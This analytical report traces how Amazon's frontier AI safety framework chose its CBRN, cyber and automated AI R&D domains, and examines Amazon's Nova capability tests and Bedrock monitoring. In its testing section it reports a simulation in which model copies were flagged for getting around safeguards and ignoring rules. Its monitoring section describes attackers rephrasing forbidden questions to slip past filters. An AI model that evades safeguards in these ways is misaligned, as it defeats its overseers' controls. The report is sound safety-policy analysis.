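Amazon's other eight answers are mostly longer and cover topics such as data centres, fairness research and university partnerships. Amazon gives ten examples of risks it tests for in Titan Text, including poor performance, privacy, fairness and alignment. It doesn't mention automated AI research or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although less than three months earlier it had promised to test future models for biological risks. It discusses hacking at length, but as a threat to its own systems and models rather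 than something a model might help with. It cites the White House commitments once, on the risks of AI-generated audio and video.

If Amazon had already chosen these three domains through its own analysis, this was an obvious place to mention them. But the government hadn't asked for a list of dangers, and Amazon may have thought Titan was too weak for weapons risks to be worth discussing.

### What Amazon took from the Frontier Model Forum

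Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded it. According to the Forum, each new member had to show that it was building or deploying frontier models and had a record of adding safeguards to them. Members share what they have learned and try to agree on how frontier AI might endanger the public. Membership therefore gave Amazon regular contact with the three companies whose frameworks were already public.

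Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which its *Publications* page dates to 8 November 2024. The paper sets out a "preliminary consensus" among member companies on what a framework should contain. It recommends that frameworks cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Other domains, such as increasingly autonomous systems, might be added later, but the Forum found no broad agreement yet on what they should be.

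Three months before Amazon published its framework, the Forum, an industry body to which Amazon belonged, had recommended two of the framework's three domains by name. The Forum had also recommended that companies explain why they chose their thresholds and describe how outsiders helped develop their frameworks. Amazon said little about why it chose its thresholds, and it acknowledged outside help in one sentence thanking METR.

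Amazon borrowed most clearly from another briefing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, dated 20 December 2024. The Forum sorted safety tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials) and by purpose (maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies).

Part 2 of Amazon's framework contains nearly all of this, cites the briefing, and uses almost the same names for the tests. The first date in the framework's file name is only seven weeks after the briefing, so Amazon either wrote this part quickly or had seen a draft of the Forum's work, which it could easily have done as a member.

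The Forum advised companies to base each maximal capability evaluation on a particular attacker, such as someone who steals the model but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much, but Amazon doesn't specify how its attackers get the model.

The taxonomy contains no list of domains, so it explains Amazon's testing vocabulary but not its choice of domains. The Forum's briefing of 7 February doesn't explain the inclusion of automated AI R&D either. Its examples of the risks that frameworks typically address are CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks, the same two as in November.

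### METR's comparison and its feedback

Automated AI R&D appears instead in METR's August 2024 comparison of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only three detailed ones it knew of at the time. Amazon's framework covers three of the four shared concerns METR listed, omitting autonomous replication. The Forum's November briefing refers readers to METR's comparison, so a member company looking for examples could easily have found it.

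METR also gave Amazon feedback directly during the framework's development. Neither organisation appears to have published the comments, so it isn't known whether METR suggested a domain, objected to an omission or only corrected details. Amazon thanked METR, but that doesn't mean METR approved the finished text. It also isn't known who at Amazon wrote the framework.

METR offers this kind of help generally. In *Published company policies*, it invites developers to get in touch and links to two example frameworks, which it calls "illustrative only". One of them, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced. It lists three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyberoffence and automated AI R&D. In a bracketed note, METR invites companies to add more.

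Amazon's framework has the same three domains as METR's, in the same order, though it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording is also similar. METR's cyber example includes the ability to "discover high-value vulnerabilities", and Amazon's threshold refers to discovering "new, high-value vulnerabilities". METR describes automating the development of frontier AI, "including AI with hazardous capabilities", and Amazon describes automating the development of frontier models "that will pose severe risk".

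Amazon may have worked from this template, but the dates don't establish that. The template is undated. It cites work from December 2024, so METR finished it then or later, and could have finished it after Amazon's framework came out. METR might also have given Amazon similar wording in its feedback, or borrowed some of Amazon's.

Amazon's framework does not include the stricter rules in METR's example, so if Amazon did use the template, it took the list without them. Under those rules, a company must halt development when it can't make a model secure enough. Before using an automated researcher internally, it must also publish a plan for keeping alignment methods in step with the model's abilities, and make a detailed case that the model wouldn't, for example, sabotage safety research.

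### The lists Amazon could have used

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two companies to publish frameworks, but that doesn't by itself show that Amazon took its categories from them. The table compares the main lists that were public before Amazon's, using the documents above and the passages that METR reproduces. It leaves out METR's undated template.

| List | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI R&D | Other risks |
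|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | No | Self-replication, tool use, societal risks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Within model autonomy | Persuasion, replication |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomy |
| Magic, 2024 | Biological, "potentially" | Yes | Yes | Replication |
| METR, August 2024 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Replication |
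| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN | To be investigated | Yes | Replication, in a checkpoint |
| US security memorandum, October 2024 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Autonomous malicious behaviour |
| Frontier Model Forum, November 2024 | CBRN | Yes | No | Autonomy, as a possible addition |
| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Deceptive alignment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | None |

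None of the earlier lists matches Amazon's exactly. CBRN is the only one of Amazon's domains that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave its own category and threshold. Amazon could have taken cyber from OpenAI and automated research from Anthropic, but it would also have had to drop persuasion and most of what OpenAI meant by autonomy.

The claim that Amazon copied its domains from OpenAI and Anthropic looks more convincing in hindsight because both companies' lists changed after Amazon published its own. In METR's December 2025 table, OpenAI's domains are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while Anthropic's are CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research and cyber operations. Both lists now closely match Amazon's.

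Google DeepMind is a more likely source than either. Its May 2024 framework, published early enough to influence Amazon's list, had separate categories for cyberattacks and machine-learning research. The revision of 4 February 2025 was even closer to Amazon's list, with the same three domains plus deceptive alignment, but it probably came too late to influence Amazon unless Amazon saw it in advance.

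Amazon's main term, Critical Capability Threshold, also resembles Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level. The two terms serve the same purpose, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used the phrase "critical capability" to name its thresholds.

Amazon could have picked up the term "Critical Capability Threshold" from Google DeepMind, but also from Magic or the Forum. METR's March 2025 comparison links to a passage of Magic's policy that contains those exact words, apparently as a heading above the entry on cyberattacks. Several other phrases in Magic's thresholds also resemble Amazon's. The Forum's November briefing refers to "critical capability and risk thresholds".

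### How many companies share the three domains

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the three most common concerns in the twelve frameworks published by March 2025. Amazon lists the same three, but they are far from equally common across the industry. In METR's table, eleven of the twelve companies, all but Cohere, cover biological or chemical weapons. Nine cover cyberattacks, or ten if Cohere's concern about malware counts. Only six cover automated AI research, and two of those, OpenAI and Microsoft, include it in a wider category of autonomy.

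Five companies covered all three domains: Amazon, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft. Microsoft's list is the closest to Amazon's, covering CBRN weapons, "offensive cyberoperations" and advanced autonomy. Microsoft, like Amazon, refers to people who would "develop and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Both companies belong to the Forum and published their frameworks at about the same time, so they may have drawn on the same discussions.

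Five of the six Forum members, all except Meta, cover automated AI research, but only one of the other six companies, Magic, does. The Forum's briefings don't explain this difference, because they hadn't recommended the domain. Members might have influenced one another in private or by reading one another's frameworks. They could also have chosen the domain independently, since several were building the most advanced models and had the most reason to think about automating their own research.

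The Frontier Model Forum later described the agreement as broader, reporting in June 2025 that "consensus is emerging" around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes fully automated AI research and systems that pursue aims conflicting with what people want. All members covered at least two of the three. A month earlier, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) had reported an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold.

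The June report also gives a rationale that Amazon's framework lacks. The Forum argues that frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it might be sudden or irreversible. Amazon could cite these features to defend its list, but they can't show why it chose the list four months earlier. The reported consensus isn't independent support either, since Amazon was one of the six members whose frameworks the Forum surveyed.

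### Three explanations

Amazon's framework has few of the distinctive features of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. We might expect more of them if Amazon had worked directly from those documents. Anthropic tied its safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI graded each risk from Low to Critical on a scorecard. Amazon does neither, and its terms for thresholds and tests are closer to those of Google DeepMind, Magic and the Forum. Some of its phrases resemble Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but by 2025 others in the industry used similar wording.

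Amazon doesn't name Anthropic or OpenAI in the framework, but this is weak evidence against copying, because companies rarely credit competitors. The sources it does credit don't show where the domains came from, because the Seoul commitments and the Forum's taxonomy contain no list of domains, and Amazon thanks METR only for feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it a reason to follow Anthropic's safety work closely, but no public document shows that it took its domains from Anthropic.

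A common source fits better. If Amazon relied on government commitments and shared industry work, its list should contain what most companies agreed on and omit what only one or two included. The list roughly matches that. It includes CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, which were in the Forum's advice, and omits persuasion, which only OpenAI's covered among the early frameworks. Amazon also describes working this way in its framework, which lists the Forum, the Partnership on AI and the US standards agency among the places where the company can "adopt recommendations from other leading companies".

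This explanation does not easily account for automated AI R&D, which neither the White House nor the Forum had recommended. METR's comparison and the US security memorandum both covered it, and Amazon could have taken it from either. But METR gave autonomous replication the same standing, and the White House had listed it too, so a common source alone doesn't explain why Amazon included automated AI R&D and left out replication.

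The common source also drew on the other developers' work. The Forum based its November advice partly on frameworks its members had already published, and METR built its 2024 comparison entirely from those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies therefore probably influenced Amazon's categories, but the influence seems to be indirect, and Google DeepMind's is at least as large as the other two's.

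Amazon's own analysis is the hardest explanation to test, because a company can do a lot of work without publishing it. The comparison with the internet in 2023 suggests that Amazon brought some of its own thinking to uplift, and it told the British government that it already did threat modelling. Details such as "interactive instruction" may well be its own. But an independent analysis should also have reflected Amazon's particular position. Amazon rents out computing power on an enormous scale, so a model that could earn money and pay for copies of itself might well run them on AWS. Amazon therefore had one of the best reasons of any company on METR's list to consider self-replication, but the framework doesn't mention it.

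## How Amazon tests for the three capabilities and what it found

Amazon has described in some detail how it tested two models against the thresholds. Krishna and colleagues published the results for Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, in July 2025, and for Nova 2.0 Lite, a newer reasoning model, in January 2026. Amazon judged that both were below all three thresholds and safe to release, so nobody outside the company has yet seen it use the later steps of its release procedure.

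### From the first test to the release decision

For the maximal capability evaluation, testers usually combine benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in a set way), expert red-teaming and uplift studies. They compare the results with the threshold for each domain. If a model is below all three thresholds, Amazon can release it with its usual protections. If a model reaches a threshold, the testing team tells the chief security officer, legal counsel and the responsible senior vice president. The development team then adds safeguards, testers check them in the safeguards evaluation, and senior leadership decides whether to release the model.

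Most of this depends on how testers compare the model with the thresholds. If they conclude that it is below them, the framework doesn't require them to tell senior leaders how close it came. In the July 2025 report, Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations", which makes the comparison look less firm than it should be. A threshold is only useful if the company sets it before seeing the results. They may have meant that the results determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, but neither report gives a score that would count as crossing it.

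For the capability test, testers also need to switch off the filters and get around refusals as far as they can, which Amazon didn't always do. A filter left on can make a dangerous model look incapable.

Amazon doesn't specify how much of the evaluation it will publish when it launches a model. Given that, the two Nova reports disclose a fair amount, though at least one of them was late. By 2 December 2025 Amazon was selling Nova Act, a product for building AI agents that runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. The full safety results came out eight weeks later. Krishna and colleagues treat those results as "indicative" of the custom version too, and report no separate tests of it.

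### Weapons knowledge and the radiological finding

For Nova Premier, Amazon used four public sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Two came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. In ProtocolQA, the model has to fix a laboratory procedure that contains one mistake. In BioLP-bench, the model writes similar corrections in its own words, and another AI model grades them. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon added the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions about practical laboratory work written by PhD-level virologists, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

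The table gives the scores from the January 2026 report. Nova Pro is an earlier and weaker Amazon model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| VCT | 322 | 15% | 30% | 29% |

None of these scores can be tied to the wording of the CBRN threshold. Amazon compares its models with one another, whereas the threshold concerns what people can do with other public tools. The threshold is also about "interactive" instruction, and a correct answer doesn't show that a model can teach. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* points out that automated tests have limited ability to model the back-and-forth of real misuse.

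The most striking results are on the VCT, where both of Amazon's newer models beat the expert average of 22.1% and scored about twice xAI's illustrative limit of 15%. Amazon didn't treat these scores as a warning sign. It may have been right, but a reader can't tell what score would have worried the company.

Amazon also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals, some of them dangerous. The test partly measured whether the model refused the right questions, so it covered safeguards as well as ability.

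Amazon used an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, for human judgement. In 2025 Nemesys gave Nova Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three specialists scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The specialists had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

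Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods, but Nemesys's evaluation wasn't one. It had no novice participants or control group, and Nemesys called its analysis exploratory. The prompts covered only biology, and the benchmarks covered mainly biology and chemistry. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was below the threshold for CBRN weapons as a whole, but it published almost no evidence about radiological or nuclear weapons.

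Amazon's testing of Nova 2.0 Lite was far better. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, compared with a median of 110 in the studies that Paskov and colleagues asked about. This time the study covered all four kinds of weapon. It found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but provided a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, improving the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics.

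### How the 2026 uplift study worked

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe what is probably the same study. Staff from Amazon and Nemesys wrote the paper together, and they too found material uplift only for radiological weapons. They had to turn the loose phrases of the CBRN threshold into criteria that testers could apply:

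- A "non-subject matter expert" has taken at least one relevant college-level course but hasn't completed a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons there is no minimum, and the upper limit is two courses.
- The weapon must be able to cause at least 100 casualties.
- "Expert-level" instruction is as good as that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience of teaching non-experts.
- "Material" uplift is both statistically significant and "of meaningful magnitude".
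- "Reliably" means that users succeed "with a given frequency".

These criteria specify details that the framework doesn't, such as the attacker's level of training and the minimum size of the attack. Amazon hasn't added them to the framework, so it could use different ones next time.

Participants played the role of an attacker and wrote a plan. One group used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists who didn't know which group each plan came from then scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success.

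Gupta and colleagues measured uplift in two ways. They compared the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups to see how much the model helps someone start from scratch. They also compared the first group's revised plans with their originals to see how much it helps someone improve an existing plan. Some of the improvement in the second comparison could have come from having another day to think, because nobody revised a plan without the model.

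Splitting the study by weapon also leaves fewer people in each comparison. If Nemesys divided 800 people evenly among four kinds of weapon and three groups, each group would have about 67 people per weapon. For each weapon, the first comparison would be between 67 people with the model and 133 without it. For a simple success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points. Ratings on a scale can detect smaller effects, but a finding of no uplift for chemical weapons, for example, is less certain than one might expect from a study of 800 people.

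If the study was the one on Nova 2.0 Lite, the model gave non-experts material uplift toward radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues add that, by one measure, expert-level instruction appeared in all four domains. The only remaining condition for the radiological threshold is that the person could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon. A study of written plans can't test this directly, since specialists can only estimate whether a plan would work.

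Amazon may well have been right that the model fell short, because making a weapon takes much more than a good plan. But its decision then depends on the condition that is hardest to measure. Krishna and colleagues also refer to an "overall" CBRN threshold, although under the framework's wording a model would cross the threshold by making any one of the four types of weapon attainable. Their conclusion that Nova 2.0 Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization" is hard to reconcile with the radiological result.

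It is unclear whether the model's protections were on during the study. Krishna and colleagues present the low results for the other three weapons as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work, which suggests the protections were on. But Gupta and colleagues caution that their results don't describe the model as deployed. If the protections were on, the study is weaker evidence of the model's maximum capability.

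### Cyber tests without an outside reviewer

Amazon's own staff ran the cyber tests, and Amazon names no outside reviewer for them in either report. On multiple-choice tests of general security knowledge, Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85%. The more useful benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 practice hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The January report gives results for all three models, with and without guidance:

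| Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| With guidance | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Nova 2.0 Lite solved twice as many puzzles as its predecessors with guidance and four times as many without. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement, which is correct in percentage points. Most of the gain came on the easiest puzzles, and three extra puzzles out of 40 is weak evidence of improvement.

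The filters were on during at least some of Nova Premier's puzzles. On one, they stopped the model before it had finished its answer. On several others, the model described a sound approach but didn't carry it out, which Krishna and colleagues attribute partly to safety training. That is possible, but the model may have lacked the skill, in which case safety training wouldn't explain the low score. If safety training did hold the model back, the test didn't measure the most it could do.

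Amazon's security teams also tested Nova Premier manually. They tried to get it to help write malware, and asked it to find since-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source programs. The second test is close to the wording of the cyber threshold, because finding an old flaw the model has never seen takes the same skill as finding a new one, though the model may have read about some of these flaws in training. Amazon doesn't report how many flaws the teams looked for or how many the model found. It reports that Nova Premier "demonstrates capable guardrails", which describes the model's safeguards rather than its ability to find flaws.

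For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon used Hack The Box, a platform with simulated company networks that people can attack legally. Testers first let the model work alone. Where it failed, they gave it more context, and finally they had a person work alongside it. This last stage comes closest to the threshold, which concerns what a person can do with the model's help. Amazon saw a marginal improvement, "within 10% of human baseline", in tests of cloud security. Amazon doesn't say how many people or tasks there were, or how skilled the people were.

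The missing skill level matters because the January report describes the attacker in the threshold as a "non-expert" in one place and, in the framework's wording, as "moderately skilled" in another. In the RAND trial for the UK government, novices gained more from AI on the easiest attack than people with technical backgrounds did, so the choice of skill level could change the result.

### Tests of automated research

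For automated AI R&D, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR built. Both reports describe three of the tasks but give no overall score.

The first task was to repair a deliberately damaged language model. Nova Premier's submission didn't run, and Nova 2.0 Lite failed when it copied in parts of the wrong size. The second task was to speed up a training program without changing its results, which Nova 2.0 Lite eventually did by trial and error. The third was to build a language model from a short list of permitted operations. Nova Premier's version ran but was no better than the one it started from, while Nova 2.0 Lite tried several designs but overlooked the need to train them.

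Low scores on these tasks, at least, are better evidence of whether a model meets the threshold than the weapons and cyber scores are. A model that struggles with individual engineering tasks can't replace every researcher at an AI company. A high score would be harder to interpret, because each task is a small, self-contained part of the job. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to choose a research direction or manage a large training run.

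METR reviewed the results for both models. It checked Nova Premier's work on six tasks and found every solution either broken or well below the reference versions. It concluded that the model was below the threshold and that better prompting or a little extra training probably wouldn't change this. METR also noticed that filters had been active during another part of the evaluation and recommended repeating some of it without them. The January report doesn't mention whether Amazon repeated it.

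METR describes the basis for its statement on Nova 2.0 Lite more carefully. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. It also received information to help rule out that Amazon had badly underestimated the model, and to put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its release. The upper limit is useful because a company can benefit from an automated researcher well before releasing it.

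In 2025 Amazon ran one more test, in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a complex goal in 100 simulated scenarios. Other AI models judged the copies for unsafe use of tools, getting around safeguards and ignoring the rules of the simulation. The judges flagged 56% of the scenarios with Nova Premier and 33% of those with Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more capable model interacts in more complex ways and so produces more behaviour that a judge might flag. They reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a critical threshold. The test had little to do with the threshold, however, since a model can ignore rules without being able to automate AI research.

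### Whether the tests could have changed the list

Amazon put much more work into testing for CBRN weapons than into the other two domains. CBRN got the most benchmarks and the only large controlled trial, while automated AI R&D got one benchmark and a respected outside reviewer. This doesn't necessarily mean Amazon considers weapons the greatest danger, because the Nova models were so far from automating research that a large study of that risk would have wasted money. The lack of outside review for the cyber results is harder to excuse, especially as Nova 2.0 Lite had improved.

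Other organisations built nearly all of the benchmarks, with the main exceptions being the chemical images and the simulated scenarios. Using outside tests makes it easier to compare models across companies and harder for Amazon to design a test that its own models would pass. It is also consistent with Amazon having taken its domains from shared industry work, although a developer that chose the same domains independently would probably have used many of the same tests.

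Test results in these domains could not easily have led Amazon to drop one from the list, because a low score shows only that the current model is safe, and the next model might score higher. A high score on a biology test also could not reveal a danger outside biology.

Of Amazon's tests, only the simulated scenarios might have led it to add a domain. Flagged behaviour was much more common in the more capable model, but Amazon doesn't report which kinds of behaviour the judges flagged. If much of it involved getting around safeguards, and the pattern had continued, Amazon would have had a reason to consider a threshold for loss of control. The figures needed a follow-up because AI judges make mistakes and "flagged for review" may cover a lot of harmless conduct. The January report lists multi-agent stress tests among its methods in the introduction but gives no results from them.

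### Ergo and the effect of open weights

No safety report on Ergo or published result under the framework has been found as of early December 2026. Ergo had been out for only a few days, so Amazon may have tested it without publishing the findings yet. But a delay does more harm with open weights, because people who have downloaded Ergo can keep their copy even if Amazon later finds a problem. If Amazon had found a problem with Nova 2.0 Lite in the eight weeks before its report came out, it could have added a filter for every customer at once.

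According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model has 1.1 trillion parameters (its weights) and works only with text. Amazon offers the files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with instructions for running Ergo in a few lines of code. Amazon's own licence covers the files, and it isn't open source. A licence can give Amazon grounds to sue, but it won't deter someone already planning a crime.

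Most of the safeguards in Amazon's framework assume that Amazon runs the model:

- **Input and output filters** work on the service that people use to reach the model. Someone running their own copy can leave them out.
- **Incident response** requires Amazon to notice misuse and cut off the person responsible. It can't see what happens on other people's computers, and it can't recall the copies.
- **Security for the weights** is there to stop theft, which has no purpose once anyone can download the files.
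- **Resistance to malicious retraining** is much weaker when users can retrain the model on their own hardware.

Safety training and the screening of training data do survive, because they affect the model itself. But a skilled user can often undo safety training with further training. Adding dangerous knowledge that was never in the training data is harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* similarly describes deployment-time safeguards as "largely absent" for open-weight models, and treats misuse testing as especially important for them.

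Ergo's safety therefore depends almost entirely on Amazon having established that it is below the thresholds. When Nova 2.0 Lite was found to help with radiological attack plans, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring and judged the model safe to release. If testers had found the same problem in Ergo, those measures would not have applied to copies that people run themselves. Amazon would have had to retrain the model, hold back the weights or accept the risk. The capability test would also have to be stricter than for a hosted model, and include what Ergo can do after someone has retrained it to stop refusing.

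Ergo's published scores are some indirect evidence that it probably couldn't replace an AI company's researchers. It scored 24.5 on FrontierML, which Amazon lists under science and machine learning, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a science benchmark Amazon also highlights, Ergo scored 21.3 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2. But a score on scientific tasks doesn't show whether a model could help a non-expert make a weapon, and Ergo's skill at programming makes its cyber abilities more of a concern.

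Running Ergo also takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. This rules out casual misuse at home, although anyone with enough money can rent suitable machines.

The framework's weapons and cyber thresholds count only uplift beyond other public tools, so Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little danger because people can already download a better model. Cornelißen reports that Ergo scored 38 on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese open-weights model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But Ergo did better on Amazon's own set of very long tasks, scoring 20.5 against Kimi's 13.1, and the ability to keep going through many steps is useful to an attacker too. To support the argument, Amazon would have to compare the two models on weapons and cyber tests.

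## Which models the framework covers

The framework applies to Ergo because Amazon built it, even though most of the safeguards don't suit open-weight models. Bedrock customers can also choose models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and others, according to AWS's security blog. The framework doesn't cover those models, however capable they are.

### "Developed by Amazon"

Amazon limits the framework to models it develops. On the first page, it promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. It repeats "developed by Amazon" when describing the framework's purpose and when specifying which models its staff must test. Elsewhere it writes "an Amazon frontier model" or "an Amazon model". One sentence in the overview more broadly rules out public deployment of any "model" that reaches a threshold, but the surrounding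 sentences are about Amazon's own models. Amazon mentions other developers only as companies to exchange information with, and it doesn't mention Bedrock.

The framework also covers only "frontier" models, a term Amazon doesn't define. In principle, Amazon could skip the tests by deciding that a new model didn't qualify. There is no sign that it has done this, and it published full results even for a model it sells as "Lite".

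Amazon kept to the same limit in its answers to the OECD, where it described itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI" but focused on its Nova models. Two years earlier, in its reply to the British government, Amazon had likewise advertised AWS's wide range of AI services while describing risk tests for its own Titan models.

Companies normally limit their frameworks to their own models. The Seoul commitments ask companies to assess their own frontier models, and California's Senate Bill 53 also places its duties on developers. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments too, so it has promised to test Claude. But Amazon also sells other companies' models, so this limit excludes a large part of what its customers use, while it excludes nothing for a company that sells only its own models.

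### A Nova model, a Claude model and a customer's own version

The table shows who is responsible for what in three cases. The third is a Nova model that a customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the customer's own examples.

| | Nova model | Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | Customer's fine-tuned Nova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests for dangerous capabilities? | Amazon, under the framework | Anthropic, under its own policy | Amazon tested the original but doesn't promise to test the new version |
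| Whose rules must the user follow? | AWS's | AWS's and Anthropic's | AWS's |
| Can AWS staff review conversations? | Only suspected child abuse material | Yes, because Anthropic requires it | Only suspected child abuse material |
| Who can cut off a customer? | AWS | AWS or Anthropic | AWS |

The whole framework applies to the Nova model. Once the model is on sale, customers share some of the safety work. AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first generation of Nova models, describes safety as "a shared responsibility between AWS and our customers".

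The framework requires nothing for the Claude model, even if Amazon's own staff became convinced that it met one of the thresholds. That is a plausible scenario. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. AWS's security chief has written that those safeguards are mainly meant to keep adversaries from using the model for "deep vulnerability research". Amazon's cyber threshold covers almost the same capability, helping someone find and exploit new, high-value flaws.

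If Amazon had built Fable 5, it might still have released it, because the framework allows the release of a model over a threshold with appropriate safeguards. But Amazon would have had to put the model through the framework's tests and approvals and publish some information about the results. These steps are optional for a model it only hosts.

The fine-tuned Nova is the hardest case because Amazon developed most of the model and the customer changed it. In its framework, Amazon says it trains its models, before customers fine-tune them, to withstand "malicious customer fine-tuning efforts" that could undo their safety training. Amazon also promises to retest deployed models before major updates, but this seems to refer to Amazon's own updates.

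If a customer trains a Nova model on thousands of virology protocols, the new version might be better at coaching a novice than the one Amazon tested, and it might refuse less often. The framework doesn't commit Amazon to testing customers' versions. Amazon is unlikely to do so routinely, since it didn't report separate tests even for the custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite behind its own product, Nova Act.

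The customer still has to follow AWS's rules, and AWS can watch for misuse. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that its classifiers, programs that sort text by possible harm, could run on models that customers had fine-tuned through Bedrock. That could catch a customer who asked dangerous questions, but it wouldn't measure the fine-tuned model's capabilities. A better precaution would be for Amazon to fine-tune the original model as an attacker might and include the result in its capability test.

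### The rules for models that Amazon only hosts

The first protection for a hosted model is its maker's own framework. Anthropic tests Claude under its Responsible Scaling Policy and applies some of the policy's conditions to the companies that host Claude. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude models that need extra safeguards because they are much more capable than earlier ones and could do more harm. The list began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and had grown to six models by November. Anthropic says its rules for these models "follow the model", including when it is hosted on Bedrock.

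AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude. Customers accept Anthropic's terms, which include its usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend them if it reasonably believes they have broken that policy. Other model makers have their own restrictions, and AWS advises public-sector customers to read them before investing in a model.

AWS's own policies also apply. Its Responsible AI Policy, last updated a month before the framework came out, explicitly covers third-party models (AWS, 2025). It prohibits seven kinds of use, including intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, harm to children and deliberately getting around safety filters. The list doesn't mention CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The closest item covers weapons that perform "a lethal function" without human control.

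AWS still restricts how people use Claude. The policy supplements AWS's general Acceptable Use Policy, makes customers responsible for obeying the law, and prohibits harming people. These are rules for users, though, and forbidding someone to build a weapon with a model doesn't establish whether the model would help them.

The last layer is monitoring. The current version of AWS's abuse detection page says that AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the model maker's. If the checks find a likely breach, AWS can ask the customer for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer.

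### How Anthropic changed the monitoring on Bedrock

AWS's monitoring became much stricter in 2026, at least for a few models. In April, AWS still promised that no human would review customers' prompts or the models' responses, and that Bedrock stored neither. It now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read conversations that a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic and checks it automatically.

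Anthropic was the reason for the change. AWS's *Data retention* says some makers require human review "as a condition of access to their models", and that AWS reviews conversations only for those makers. As of November 2026, the requirement applied to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. A filter that looks at each request separately could miss the pattern. It could also miss a long espionage campaign in which each step looks innocent.

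The reviewer has also changed. In June, AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the model's maker. The data now stays inside AWS, so if someone misuses Fable 5.1 through Bedrock, AWS can see the conversation but Anthropic, which made the model, can't.

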